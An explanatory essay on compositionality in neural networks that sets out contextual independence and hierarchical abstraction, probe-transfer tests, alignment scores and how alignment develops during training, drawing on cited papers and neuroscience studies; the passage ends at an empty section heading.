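# Compositionality in neural networks: contextual independence and hierarchical abstraction

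## What compositionality and its two properties mean

Compositionality is the property of building complex things out of simpler, reusable ones in a regular way. Linguists and logicians developed the idea for language, where anyone who knows the words and the grammar can understand a sentence that nobody has said before. Researchers who study artificial neural networks ask whether networks build their internal representations in a similar way. A network that handles coloured shapes might have reusable representations of red, blue, square and circle, or it might have an unrelated pattern for every combination. Two properties make the question precise. Contextual independence means that a network represents a part the same way whatever surrounds it. Hierarchical abstraction means that it computes its higher-level representations from its lower-level ones.

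### From sentences to activations

According to the principle of compositionality, the meaning of a complex expression is "a function of the meanings of its ..." and of how syntax combines them. This is the linguist Barbara Partee's wording, quoted in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025). In "the kitten sleeps quietly", an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, "the" and "kitten" combine into one meaning, "sleeps" and "quietly" combine into another, and those two combine into the meaning of the sentence. According to *The Case for Compositionality* (Szabó, 2008), the principle always includes an unstated "that's all" clause, which means that nothing besides the parts and their combination determines the meaning of the whole. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language*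 explains, it follows that the meaning of a sentence cannot depend directly on the earlier conversation or on the speaker's intentions, although the meanings of single words may.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) extends the principle beyond language to road signs, where a red circle with a diagonal bar means much the same thing on a sign with a left-turn arrow as on one with a truck. Extending it to neural networks requires defining some terms.

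A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. An image enters as pixel values, while text is split into tokens (words or fragments of words), each of which the network replaces with a list of numbers. A series of layers then transforms these lists. Each layer typically multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and each place in the list is a unit, or neuron. The whole list is a vector, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. A vector of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, so researchers speak of directions and distances between representations.

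Most large language models and many vision models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token and revises these vectors in a series of blocks. Each block has an attention step, in which a token's vector takes in information from other tokens' vectors, and a second step that processes each vector separately. Because attention can carry information between any two tokens, the design of a transformer guarantees neither contextual independence nor any particular order of assembly, and a transformer can have these properties only by learning them.

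Research on compositionality often uses linear probes and interventions. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to check whether a weighted sum of them passes a threshold. A probe that can tell red from blue shows that the activations carry the colour in an easily readable form, but the network may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by altering the activations partway through the calculation and observing the output. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, did this with a photograph of a red rose. They removed each vector's component along the "red" direction and added the same amount along the "blue" direction, and the model then described a blue rose. In an interchange intervention, researchers swap part of a representation between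 two inputs and check whether the output changes as predicted.

Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, apply the principle to neural networks by treating vectors of activations as "meanings". They identify three problems with doing so. First, a pattern of activations has no given list of parts or structure, whereas a sentence has words and linguists can supply a grammar. Second, the principle allows any function to combine the parts, even one that looks up an arbitrary answer for each combination, as a dictionary of idioms does for "kick the bucket". Third, it classifies representations only as compositional or not, when compositionality should be a matter of degree. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports a formal result that strengthens the second objection by showing that, under the usual formalisations, any assignment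 of meanings can be recast as a compositional one.

Elmoznino and colleagues propose the ratio C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W). K(Z) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a set of representations Z, and K(Z|W) is the length of the shortest program that does so given W, a description of each representation as a string of parts. The ratio is high when the representations are rich but a simple rule produces them from their parts. It is intractable to compute exactly and takes some work to estimate. Contextual independence and hierarchical abstraction are less general, but experimenters can test for them more directly, especially with inputs made from known parts.

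### Contextual independence

The standard illustration has two factors, colour and shape, with two values each. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, build their theory on it. Suppose that a layer had only two units, so that every input becomes a pair of numbers, and compare two possible layouts:

| Input | Layout A | Layout B |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
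| Blue square | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Red circle | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Blue circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In layout A, changing blue to red adds (1, 0) to both the square and the circle, so both shapes share one "red" direction. In layout B, the same change adds (1, 0) to the square but (0, −1) to the circle. These steps are at right angles, so the network marks red differently for each shape and has no general "red" direction.

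A linear probe trained only on the squares would learn to classify a shape as red when its first number exceeds one half. In layout A, this probe classifies both circles correctly. In layout B, both circles have a zero in first place, so the probe classifies both as blue and gets the red one wrong. A linear probe trained on all four inputs can still separate the colours in layout B, because 4x − 2y − 1, where x and y are the two numbers, is positive for both red shapes and negative for both blue ones. Success by a probe trained on every context is therefore weak evidence of contextual independence. A better test is to leave one context out of the training and test the probe there.

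A little algebra shows where the layouts part. Let s be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. Following the decomposition that Yang and colleagues use, one can write any such set of four vectors as

v = v₀ + s·a + c·b + sc·d

where v₀ is the average, a is the contribution of shape, b is the contribution of colour, and d is the interaction term, the part that depends on the combination. Going from blue to red changes a square's vector by 2(b + d) and a circle's vector by 2(b − d). These changes are equal only when d is zero. In layout A it is zero, and in layout B it is (¼, ¼). Trained networks usually fall somewhere between having no interaction and having a large one, which is why researchers grade them, for instance with an alignment score that takes the cosine of the angle between the two colour directions (1 in layout A, 0 in layout B).

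Layout A is a factorised representation, in which each factor has its own direction. These directions do not have to align with single units. If all four points of layout A were rotated by 45 degrees, each unit would respond to both colour and shape, but the step from blue to red would still be the same for squares and circles. Some researchers use "disentangled" only for the stricter case of one unit per factor, while others use it for any factorised representation.

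For the coloured shapes, the context of red is another factor of the same object, while for a phrase in a sentence, it is the surrounding words. In both cases, contextual independence requires the representation to stay the same when the context changes. A network that meets this requirement gives "red apples" the same vector in "red apples are delicious" and "she sold red apples".

### Hierarchical abstraction

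*Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (Ferry, Ching and Kawai, 2023) uses "abstraction" to mean a representation that a network shares between inputs that have a meaningful feature in common but otherwise differ. An open eye and a closed eye look different, but a network might give both a vector that marks "eye". Hierarchical abstraction concerns the next level, where eyes, a nose and a mouth make up a face.

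There are two ways to get a representation of the face. In a hierarchical code, the network first computes vectors for the eyes, nose and mouth and then computes the face from them:

face = g(eyes, nose, mouth, their positions)

In a flat code, the network computes the face straight from the raw input:

face = f(pixels)

A network with a flat code may well have vectors for eyes and mouths too, for some other purpose. Probes would find the eye, the mouth and the face in either network, so probes alone cannot tell the two codes apart. Researchers can test for the difference by replacing the eye's vector while leaving the pixels unchanged. The face's vector should then change in the hierarchical network but not in the flat one. Ferry and colleagues draw the same distinction for their own transformer, between a "hierarchical representation hypothesis" and a "flat" one.

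Papers use the word "hierarchy" for at least three different things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence of another. The face is an example of a part-whole hierarchy, in which wholes consist of parts. A category hierarchy orders concepts by generality. The category "animal" includes "dog", but a dog is not a part of an animal. A network could have a tidy category hierarchy, with the vectors for dogs and cats close together and those for trucks far away, without combining parts into wholes. Ferry and colleagues' dataset also contains a small category hierarchy, because its "fuzzy" objects appear in several slightly different versions. Recognising that two versions belong to the same class means moving to a more general category, not combining parts into a whole.

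The third use refers only to depth, the number of layers. Depth alone does not make a network hierarchical in a useful sense, because every layer of a deep network computes its output from the layer before, and the term would then apply to all deep networks. A layer may only pass a vector on, or it may refine a representation of the whole that was never built from its parts. Levels of parts also don't have to match levels of processing. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025), a proposal about the neocortex, holds that the brain can learn several levels of composition with as few as two cortical regions, because the regions can attend to different parts of an object one after another.

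### How the properties connect

The logician Richard Montague gave the principle of compositionality a mathematical form, which Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, state for phrases with two parts:

m(s) = φ(m(left), m(right))

Here m(s) is the meaning, or vector, of a phrase s, "left" and "right" are the two parts of s, and φ is the rule that combines them. Applying φ repeatedly, up a tree from single words to the full sentence, is the strictest form of hierarchical abstraction.

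Murty and colleagues point out that such a φ exists only if the contents of s fully determine m(s). Suppose that "red apples" had one vector in one sentence and a different vector in another, while "red" and "apples" kept the same vectors in both. Then φ would have to return two outputs for one pair of inputs, which no function does. One might try to escape by letting the vectors of the words vary as well. But in a bottom-up computation the words come first, before anything outside them has had an effect, so each word starts with the same vector everywhere. The same then holds for every two-word phrase, for every phrase built on those, and so on up the tree. A strictly bottom-up hierarchy therefore requires contextual independence of every constituent from what lies outside it. (Murty and colleagues turn this into a measurement, the tree projection, by searching for the way of bracketing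 a sentence that makes its phrases vary least with context.)

Natural language does not fully meet the condition, and idioms and pronouns are among the exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the principle that allows for some of these exceptions, in which the meaning of the whole in any one context depends on the meanings the parts have in that context. This version keeps composition but does not require a part to mean the same thing in every context.

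A network can do something similar if attention lets the mouth alter the eye's vector before the network assembles the face. The face would still be built from the vectors of its parts, so the code would be hierarchical in the looser sense, but the eye's vector would depend on its neighbours. Only the strict, bottom-up kind of hierarchy implies contextual independence.

In the other direction there is no implication at all. Layout A is perfectly factorised, and a network could produce it by reading colour and shape separately from the pixels and setting the results side by side. No higher level rests on a lower one. *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory* (2026) has a distinction that fits this case, between "flat compositionality", which combines concepts in a single step, and "recursive compositionality", which combines them hierarchically. (Its "flat" differs from the flat code for faces above. Flat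 compositionality does combine parts, only once, whereas the flat code for a face bypasses them.)

### Behaviour and representation

Both properties concern a network's internals, so correct outputs are not enough to establish either. In *From Frege to ChatGPT*, Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) retell an example by the philosopher Gareth Evans. A toy language has 10 names and 10 predicates, giving 100 possible sentences. One speaker knows the meanings of the 20 words and a rule for combining them. Another has a list with a separate entry for each sentence. The two behave identically on those 100 sentences. Evans suggested introducing a new name in a single sentence and testing whether the speaker then understands it with the other nine predicates. Only the speaker who knows the rule would, because the other speaker's list has no entries for those nine sentences.

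That test made sense for Evans's two speakers because there were only two candidates, but a large network can get an answer right in many more ways. Vegner and colleagues therefore separate behavioural systematicity, the ability to handle new combinations correctly, from representational systematicity, which requires the internal representations to have reusable parts. They argue that correct behaviour is evidence of such representations only if the task rules out other ways of succeeding, and that even then one has to examine the network's internals to be sure.

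Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give a visible example of this difference in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred images by choosing the ones they liked. Each image was drawn by a small network that takes in a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, and one of these networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues gave a second network the same layers, started it from random weights and trained it in the conventional way until it drew an effectively identical skull. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, distinct neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth, and changing a single weight can open or close the mouth while the rest of the skull stays intact. In the trained network, the two halves do not become symmetric until the output layer, and changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless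 ways. Only the bred network has anything like reusable parts, although both have the same depth and behaviour. However, each network draws only one picture, and Kumar and colleagues offer the extension to large models as a hypothesis.

Conversely, Vegner and colleagues note that a model with systematic representations in one component may still fail on new combinations because a later component, closer to the output, lacks such representations.

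## Why the two properties might help interpretation and generalisation

Networks with reusable parts should be easier to understand and should cope better with new combinations of familiar things. Ferry and colleagues express this expectation, calling factorised representations and part-whole hierarchies a "computationally advantageous" way to organise abstractions. Most arguments for this expectation predate large language models, and each depends on premises that a trained network may not satisfy.

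### The argument from human language

People understand sentences that they have never heard before, an ability that philosophers call productivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the usual explanation in three steps:

1. A new sentence consists of constituents that follow certain rules of combination.
2. Speakers know what the constituents mean, and they know the rules.
3. Anyone who knows both can work out what the whole sentence means.

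The last step makes sense if the structure and the parts determine the meaning of the whole, which is the principle of compositionality. A companion argument starts from systematicity. Someone who understands "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" can generally also understand "the dog is awake", and again the obvious explanation is that they take the sentences apart and recombine the pieces. According to Russin and colleagues, many philosophers and cognitive scientists thought this explanation was "the only game in town" and used it to argue against neural networks, whose design does not guarantee such pieces.

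Szabó calls the case "surprisingly weak". Suppose a speaker who knows "apples are red" and "bananas are yellow" also understands "bananas are red". At most, it follows that the four phrases together fix the meaning of the new sentence, not that "bananas" and "are red" fix it by themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example from chess, where the line "Nb5" records that a knight moved to b5 but not which knight. Readers work that out from the earlier moves. They can follow games they have never seen, so their understanding is productive, although they cannot get the full move from the symbols in the line. Large language models may be another example, since they handle new sentences and researchers are still working out whether they do so compositionally.

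These objections challenge inferring a system's structure from its abilities. For neural networks, it is more useful to infer abilities from structure, by predicting that a network with reusable parts will succeed on new combinations. The chess example doesn't undermine that inference, but it does show that a system can generalise without contextual independence. The claim to test is therefore that contextual independence helps generalisation, not that it is necessary.

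### Counting what a person has to understand

The argument about interpretation starts from a human limit, which is that nobody can hold a whole network in mind at once. To reverse-engineer one, according to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, people need to be able to split its representations into pieces that they can think about separately, and they also need some way of finding the pieces. (For large models, researchers often try to find them with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features.)

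Suppose that the inputs vary in ten factors, such as colour, shape and size, and that each factor has five possible values. There are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations but only 10 × 5 = 50 values. Someone who studied one combination a minute, day and night, would need more than 18 years to get through them all, while the 50 values would take less than an hour. The argument then goes:

1. The network's representation of an input consists of one part for each factor.
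2. Each part means the same thing in every combination.
3. A person can work out what each part means and how the parts combine.
4. So a person who understands 50 parts and one rule understands the representations of all 9,765,625 inputs.

The argument is still useful if its second premise, contextual independence, holds only approximately. If factors interact only in pairs, so that red looks a little different on a square than on a circle, the person has 1,125 further cases to check (45 pairs of factors with 25 combinations each). Interactions among three factors add another 15,000. The person has to go back to the full list only when all ten factors interact at once.

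Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, makes the same argument with coloured shapes. A local code, as neuroscientists call it, has one neuron for each combination of colour and shape. Each neuron has one clear meaning, such as "red square", but there are as many neurons to study as there are combinations. In a compositional code, some neurons stand for colours and others for shapes, so the number of things to understand grows only in proportion to the number of features. Neurons can therefore have clear meanings without this slower growth. A linear probe can also succeed without it, because the probe can read "red" from the local code by adding up all the neurons for red things, although that code has no feature for red.

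Hierarchy also helps, by letting explanations build on each other. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, assume that the concepts useful for describing the world form a hierarchy, with more abstract concepts defined in terms of less abstract ones. If a network's concepts do the same, a person who already understands its vectors for eyes, noses and mouths can describe its face vector as a certain arrangement of them. Suppose a face has four parts, each part has four edges, and each edge covers 16 pixels. Explaining the face directly in terms of pixels involves 256 of them, while the hierarchical explanation involves only four parts, and anyone who wants to know more about the eye can look one level down. But this saves work only if the eye vector means the same thing in every face. Otherwise the person has to study it again each time, so the argument from hierarchy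 also depends on contextual independence.

### Recombining parts

Bengio and colleagues also assume that separate factors generate the data and that, "for the most part", what a learner learns about one factor generalises to many settings of the others. They conclude that a good representation should separate the factors. Many later papers on disentangled representations took up this proposal.

The coloured shapes from the previous section show why this should help with new combinations. In layout A, a red square was (1, 1), a blue square (0, 1) and a red circle (1, 0). Someone who knows these three vectors can predict the fourth by taking the red circle and adding the step from red to blue:

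blue circle = red circle + (blue square − red square) = (1, 0) + (−1, 0) = (0, 0)

This matches the blue circle's position in layout A. In layout B, the red circle is at (0, −1), so the same sum predicts (−1, −1), but the blue circle is at (0, 0). The interaction term causes this error, so in layout B the fourth combination can't be reliably predicted from the three known ones.

Ten factors with five values each give 9,765,625 possible inputs. If the factors do not interact, the vectors for 41 of these inputs determine all the others by addition and subtraction. The 41 are any one input and, for each factor, the four inputs that differ from it only in that factor. If later layers read colour from a direction shared by all inputs, they will also read it correctly, without further training, from combinations that were not in the training data.

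The proviso covers combinations absent from the network's training data, so one of Szabó's worries about language applies to networks too. The sentences people hear may not be a fair sample of all possible sentences, since speakers would presumably avoid the ones whose meaning nobody could work out in the usual way. Likewise, a network might represent red with the same direction in every combination in its training data but with a different direction in a rare combination absent from that data, so regularity on familiar inputs is evidence for the premise but does not prove it.

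Contextual independence also does not require discarding information. Bengio and colleagues distinguish merely invariant features, which lose whatever they are insensitive to, from representations that separate the factors and keep all of them. A network that ignored shape would represent red the same way everywhere, but it could not tell a red square from a red circle. Bengio and colleagues recommend separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical, because it is hard to know in advance which factors a later task will need.

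### Reusing parts

Besides handling new inputs through recombination, a network can reuse features to reduce how much it has to learn. Bengio and colleagues give a counting argument for this. A decision tree or a nearest-neighbour classifier needs roughly N parameters to distinguish N regions of the input, because each region has its own parameters. A code with N features that can each be on or off independently can distinguish up to 2ᴺ regions, or about a million for 20 features. It can do this because each parameter is used for many inputs, including inputs that do not resemble each other.

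Depth gives a network more ways to reuse the same units. A network with six layers of ten units has 60 units but a million routes from the first layer to the last, each using those units in a different way. Bengio and colleagues cite proofs that, for some families of functions, a deep circuit can be exponentially smaller than one that is too shallow. They add that a function with fewer parameters should take fewer examples to learn. This is an expectation from general learning theory, while the proofs are about the size of circuits and do not establish what training will produce.

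Researchers often cite human learning as evidence that reuse saves data. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) discusses a strange two-wheeled vehicle that an adult may need to see only once to recognise others of its kind. On their account, the adult represents it as two wheels joined by a platform, which supports a post with handlebars on top. The adult already knows these parts and relations from scooters, cars, motorcycles and unicycles, and so has little to learn except the arrangement. Handwritten characters are similarly made of pen strokes, which are made of smaller movements. In the video game Frostbite, the same birds, fish and ice floes recur, and a player who represents each bird as an instance of the same object does not have to learn about birds again when a new level contains more of them.

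Lake and colleagues expected neural networks to benefit in the same way if they could adopt such representations. But they thought a learner also needs to represent how the parts are related, since two wheels, a post and handlebars in a heap are not a vehicle. They argued that people use their knowledge of causes to tell which arrangements make sense. How quickly people learn is therefore evidence for reusable parts, relations and causal knowledge together, and does not show how much the parts would contribute alone.

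Interpretation and generalisation both depend on parts keeping the same meaning across contexts, so one might expect them to fail together. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) reports that when one variable affects the answer along several paths, transformers learn context-dependent states that undermine both interpretation and generalisation.

### Premises that can fail

**The combining rule must be simple.** Knowing 50 parts is of little use if the rule for combining them is a table with 9,765,625 entries. Even ordinary phrases can need more than one rule. Szabó points out that "red apple" and "pink grapefruit" have the same grammar, but "red" describes the apple's skin and "pink" describes the grapefruit's flesh. The rule can be allowed to vary, but without limits on how it varies, a language would count as compositional even if its rule was to flip a coin. Szabó concludes that the substance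 of the theory lies in these limits. *What makes Models Compositional?* (Ram, Klinger and Gray, 2024) makes a related point mathematically. It defines a measure of how complex a compositional function is, and its guarantees about what a model can express and how systematically it generalises depend on that definition.

A factorised code helps only if later layers use it. Vegner and colleagues noted that a factorised representation in one component does not help with new combinations if a later component lacks one. Understanding the first component's representation would also not explain what the network does.

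**Interpretation requires factors that people can name.** A network could build everything from 50 reusable parts, none of which people have a word for. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) raises the possibility of "ID" vectors, which encode information by reference and not by value. Such a vector might work like a cloakroom ticket, whose number shows which coat belongs to which person but describes neither. A researcher who found one would have a feature of the network that could not be interpreted in terms of its inputs, processing or outputs. This would hinder only interpretation, because a network can generalise well with parts that nobody can name.

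**The task itself must be compositional.** If the right answer depends on the particular combination of parts, a network that treats them independently will get it wrong. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large general-purpose models, credits compositionality with better interpretability and data efficiency but cautions that it can limit what a representation can express, especially exceptions and correlations with context. Its example is that red wine is not the same as red onion. The report recommends seeking a better balance between compositionality and sensitivity to context.

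Olah's coloured shapes illustrate this drawback more precisely. Suppose a neuron should fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. This is easy with a local code, which has a neuron for each combination, but no weighted sum of separate colour and shape neurons can do it. The two sums that should be high have the same combined total as the two that should be low, because each pair uses black, white, circle and triangle once, so no threshold can separate them. Another nonlinear layer can solve the problem, but only by representing the combinations, which reintroduces interaction terms. The simple compositional code also struggles with two objects at once, because a red circle beside a blue square activates the same neurons as a blue circle beside a red square.

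Letting features combine freely also uses up capacity. Olah calculates that 20 on-off neurons can store only 20 features if every combination of features must be possible. If the features never occur together, the same neurons can store about a million, although reading them out takes a nonlinear step. A network that has many features to represent and few neurons may therefore do better at its training task with a code whose parts do not combine freely.

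## Testing whether a concept is represented the same way in every context

As layout B showed, a linear probe can read a concept correctly in every context even if the network marks the concept differently each time. Having more units makes this easier. Suppose a network gave every combination of factors its own unrelated random vector. With enough units, a probe could pick out the half of the combinations that are red, but it could pick out any other half just as well. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) points out that representations can support a task equally well and still have different geometries.

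Researchers test for contextual independence with the alignment score and with probe transfer, which means testing a probe in a context left out of its training.

### Probe transfer

The standard version of the test comes from neuroscience. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw one of four images, two of which required it to release a button and two to keep holding it. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to every image reversed without warning. The monkeys usually got the first image after a reversal wrong, but then did better than chance on images they had not yet seen under the new rules. They had therefore inferred that the rules had changed.

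The concept of interest is which of the two rule sets is in force. (Bernardi and colleagues call the rule sets "contexts", but in the sense used so far, the contexts are the different images.) Four images under two rule sets make eight conditions, and the test goes as follows:

1. Sort the eight conditions into two groups of four, one for each rule set.
2. Set aside one condition from each group.
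3. Train a linear probe to tell the rule sets apart on the other six conditions.
4. Test the probe, unchanged, on the two conditions set aside.
5. Repeat this for all 16 ways of choosing the two conditions, and average the accuracies.
6. Compare the average with the accuracies that result from moving the eight conditions to random positions.

Neuroscientists use the term "cross-condition generalisation performance" for a probe's average accuracy on conditions left out of its training data. In an ordinary test, researchers hold out only individual trials, so the training data include every condition.

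The two tests can give very different results. Just after an image appeared, an ordinary probe could decode the rule set from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but transfer accuracy was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex just before an image, ordinary accuracy was about the same, and transfer accuracy was about 80%. The result also depended on timing within a region, since the rule set did transfer in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex before the image appeared. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the neurons may lose the transferable format when they combine the rule set with the image to reach a decision, because the decision requires them to respond to the particular combination.

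They found the same contrast in a small artificial network trained to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were above 4. There are 35 ways to divide the eight digits into two groups of four. Ordinary probes on the last hidden layer could read nearly all of these divisions almost perfectly, including arbitrary ones. Transfer was above chance only for the two divisions that the network had learned to report.

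When the monkeys made mistakes, transfer for the rule set was lower by about 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and 7 in each of the two prefrontal areas. Bernardi and colleagues contrast this with ordinary probe accuracy, which did not fall significantly. But the average falls in ordinary accuracy were still 5 to 7 points, with much wider margins of error, so the data cannot rule out a real drop.

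The animal had encountered all eight conditions many times, including those the researchers held out when training the probe. Similarly, the combinations held out from a probe are usually in the network's training data. Even if the probe transfers well to them, the network could still represent the concept along a different direction for combinations that were not in its training data.

Successful transfer does not require identical codes either. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded hippocampal neurons while people chased moving prey in a simple video game. The ten main directions of variation in the code for the player's own position captured 71% of that code's variation, but only 12% of the variation in the code for the caught prey's position. Linear decoders trained on one agent's position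 still worked for others.

### The alignment score and the interaction term

Transfer accuracy depends on several things, including how noisy the representations are and where the probe puts its threshold. The alignment score depends only on direction. For the coloured shapes, let u_red be the average vector for red squares minus the average for red circles, and let u_blue be the same difference for the blue ones. The alignment score α for shape is the cosine of the angle between u_red and u_blue. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Bernardi and colleagues introduced this measure together with probe transfer. Their eight conditions give four such directions, so they average the cosines over all six pairs of directions, using the matching of conditions that gives the highest average.

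The decomposition v = v₀ + s·a + c·b + sc·d, with a for shape, b for colour and d for their interaction, shows what lowers the score. The two shape directions are

u_red = 2(a + d) and u_blue = 2(a − d)

If a and d are at right angles, the cosine simplifies to

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = ‖d‖² / ‖a‖²

The double bars denote a vector's length, so ν measures the strength of the interaction relative to the concept. With no interaction, α is 1. It falls to 0.5 when ν is one third, reaches 0 when the two terms are equally long, and is negative when the interaction term is longer.

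A representation can score high for one factor and low for another. In layout B, α is 0 for colour, but the cosine for shape, computed from the four vectors, is about 0.89. Anyone claiming contextual independence therefore has to name the concept as well as the network.

The score is related to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode high-level concepts as directions. The usual example is that the step from "queen" to "king" is roughly parallel to the step from "woman" to "man". Many methods for detecting or editing concepts in a network rely on this hypothesis, including the edit that turned a red rose blue. In the formal version, every change in one concept, with the others held fixed, must move the representation in the same direction. Yang and colleagues prove that for two binary factors this is equivalent to α = 1, so α measures how nearly the hypothesis holds.

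An α of 1 is a slightly weaker condition than having no interaction term, because the steps may differ in length. For example, if going from circle to square adds (2, 0) to a red object and (1, 0) to a blue one, α is 1, but there is still an interaction.

An α of 1 does not guarantee transfer either. Suppose that the vectors are as follows:

| | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
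| Blue | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |

Both shape steps are (1, 0), so the alignment is perfect. But a probe trained on the red objects would classify anything with a first number above one half as a square, and it would misclassify every blue circle because changing the colour also moves objects along the shape direction. The probe would work if its threshold were corrected using the average of the blue objects. Bernardi and colleagues mention this kind of failure, in which the four points form a parallelogram rather than a rectangle, along with failures caused by noise or by test conditions that lie too close together.

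### From alignment to transfer error

Once the threshold has been corrected, the alignment score predicts the error of a transferred probe. Yang and colleagues derive the prediction for a shape probe that points along u_red and is then used on blue objects:

1. Measure each blue object from the midpoint between the average blue square and the average blue circle. The two averages then lie at +u_blue/2 and −u_blue/2.
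2. Along the probe's direction, these averages are at +α‖u‖/2 and −α‖u‖/2, where ‖u‖ is the length of u_blue. Poor alignment brings the two classes closer together as the probe reads them.
3. Individual objects scatter around their average. Assume that the scatter along the probe's direction follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
4. The probe makes an error when the scatter carries an object past the midpoint, which happens with probability

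error ≈ Φ(−α‖u‖ / 2σ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The ratio ‖u‖/2σ describes how well separated the blue classes are for a given amount of noise. The formula gives these errors for two values of the ratio:

| Alignment score α | Error if ‖u‖/2σ = 2 | Error if ‖u‖/2σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 34% | 21% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
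| −0.5 | 84% | 98% |

At zero alignment, the probe performs at chance regardless of separation. Below zero, it does worse than chance because the direction that indicates "square" among red objects indicates "circle" among blue ones. The second column also shows that a strongly marked concept can transfer well with only moderate alignment, so low error doesn't prove that α is close to 1. This may partly explain why decoders transferred in the hippocampus even though the codes overlapped so little.

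### How alignment arises in training

Yang and colleagues also work out how α changes while a network learns. Their basic model has two layers of weights, one that turns inputs into representations and one that turns representations into outputs, with no nonlinear function between them. There are two factors, shape and colour, with two values each, and all four combinations are equally common. The shape, colour and interaction terms are at right angles to one another, and swapping "square" with "circle" or "red" with "blue" throughout leaves the pattern of similarities unchanged. They also assume that the output layer is always the best possible one for the current representations. In simulations, this assumption distorted the early part of training but mattered little later.

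Both the inputs and the targets (the desired outputs) can contain interactions. The targets contain none if the network only has to report shape and colour separately, but they contain one if it also has to report whether an object belongs to the group "red squares and blue circles". Let νx be the ratio of interaction strength to shape strength in the inputs and νy the same ratio in the targets.

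Under these assumptions, each term of the representation grows independently. Let p be the strength of a term, proportional to its squared length, and let k be the product of its strength in the inputs and in the targets. Then

rate of growth of p = 2γkp / (1 + γp)²

where γ is a constant that is larger when the training penalises large output weights less. While p is small, it grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to k. Once p is large, growth slows down, and p becomes proportional to the square root of k. The ratio of the interaction to shape therefore ends up at √(νxνy), and the final alignment is

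α∞ = (1 − √(νxνy)) / (1 + √(νxνy))

For example, if νx is 0.4 and νy is 0.1, the square root of their product is 0.2, so α∞ = 0.8/1.2 ≈ 0.67. If either the inputs or the targets have no interaction, α∞ is 1, as in ordinary classification with separate labels for shape and colour. Next-word prediction generally does not meet this condition, because the target is one word drawn from many possible ones, so interactions in the targets can matter.

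The initial weights do not affect this final value, but they strongly affect α during training. In the example, k is 25 times as large for shape as for the interaction. If all the weights start tiny, the shape term becomes large while the interaction is still negligible, and α comes close to 1. Shape then slows down, the interaction catches up and α falls towards 0.67, so a high score partway through training does not guarantee a high score later. The smaller the initial weights, the longer α stays close to 1, and this phase may outlast any practical training run. With very large initial weights, α hardly exceeds its final value.

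Adding layers gives the targets more influence. For a network with L hidden layers, the result of Yang and colleagues amounts to replacing √(νxνy) with νx^(1/(L+1)) · νy^(L/(L+1)). In the example, the final alignment of the last hidden layer rises from 0.67 with one hidden layer to 0.75 with three and 0.79 with eight. It cannot exceed 0.82, the alignment of the targets themselves. Alignment also increases from layer to layer within one network. Both effects reverse if the inputs are better aligned than the targets.

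To test whether any of these results hold in more realistic networks, Yang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks, which are nonlinear, on images of red and blue cubes and spheres. The size and orientation of the objects varied at random, as did the colours of the floor and walls. Averaged over 20 runs, the highest alignment reached during training was lower when the initial weights were larger. Final alignment increased with network depth (from two to eight blocks of layers) and from one layer to the next. These results support the predicted directions of the effects, but not the exact formulas.

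They found a similar trend in recordings from the macaque visual system. They used pictures of boats, tables, fruits and animals, which differ in whether they are natural and whether they have limbs. For both concepts, alignment was about 0.68 higher in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, than in the earlier area V4. A probe for limbs had a transfer accuracy of 60% in the inferior temporal cortex and 37% in V4. The 37% is below the 50% expected from guessing, as the formula predicts when alignment is negative.

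### Nonlinearities and two large models

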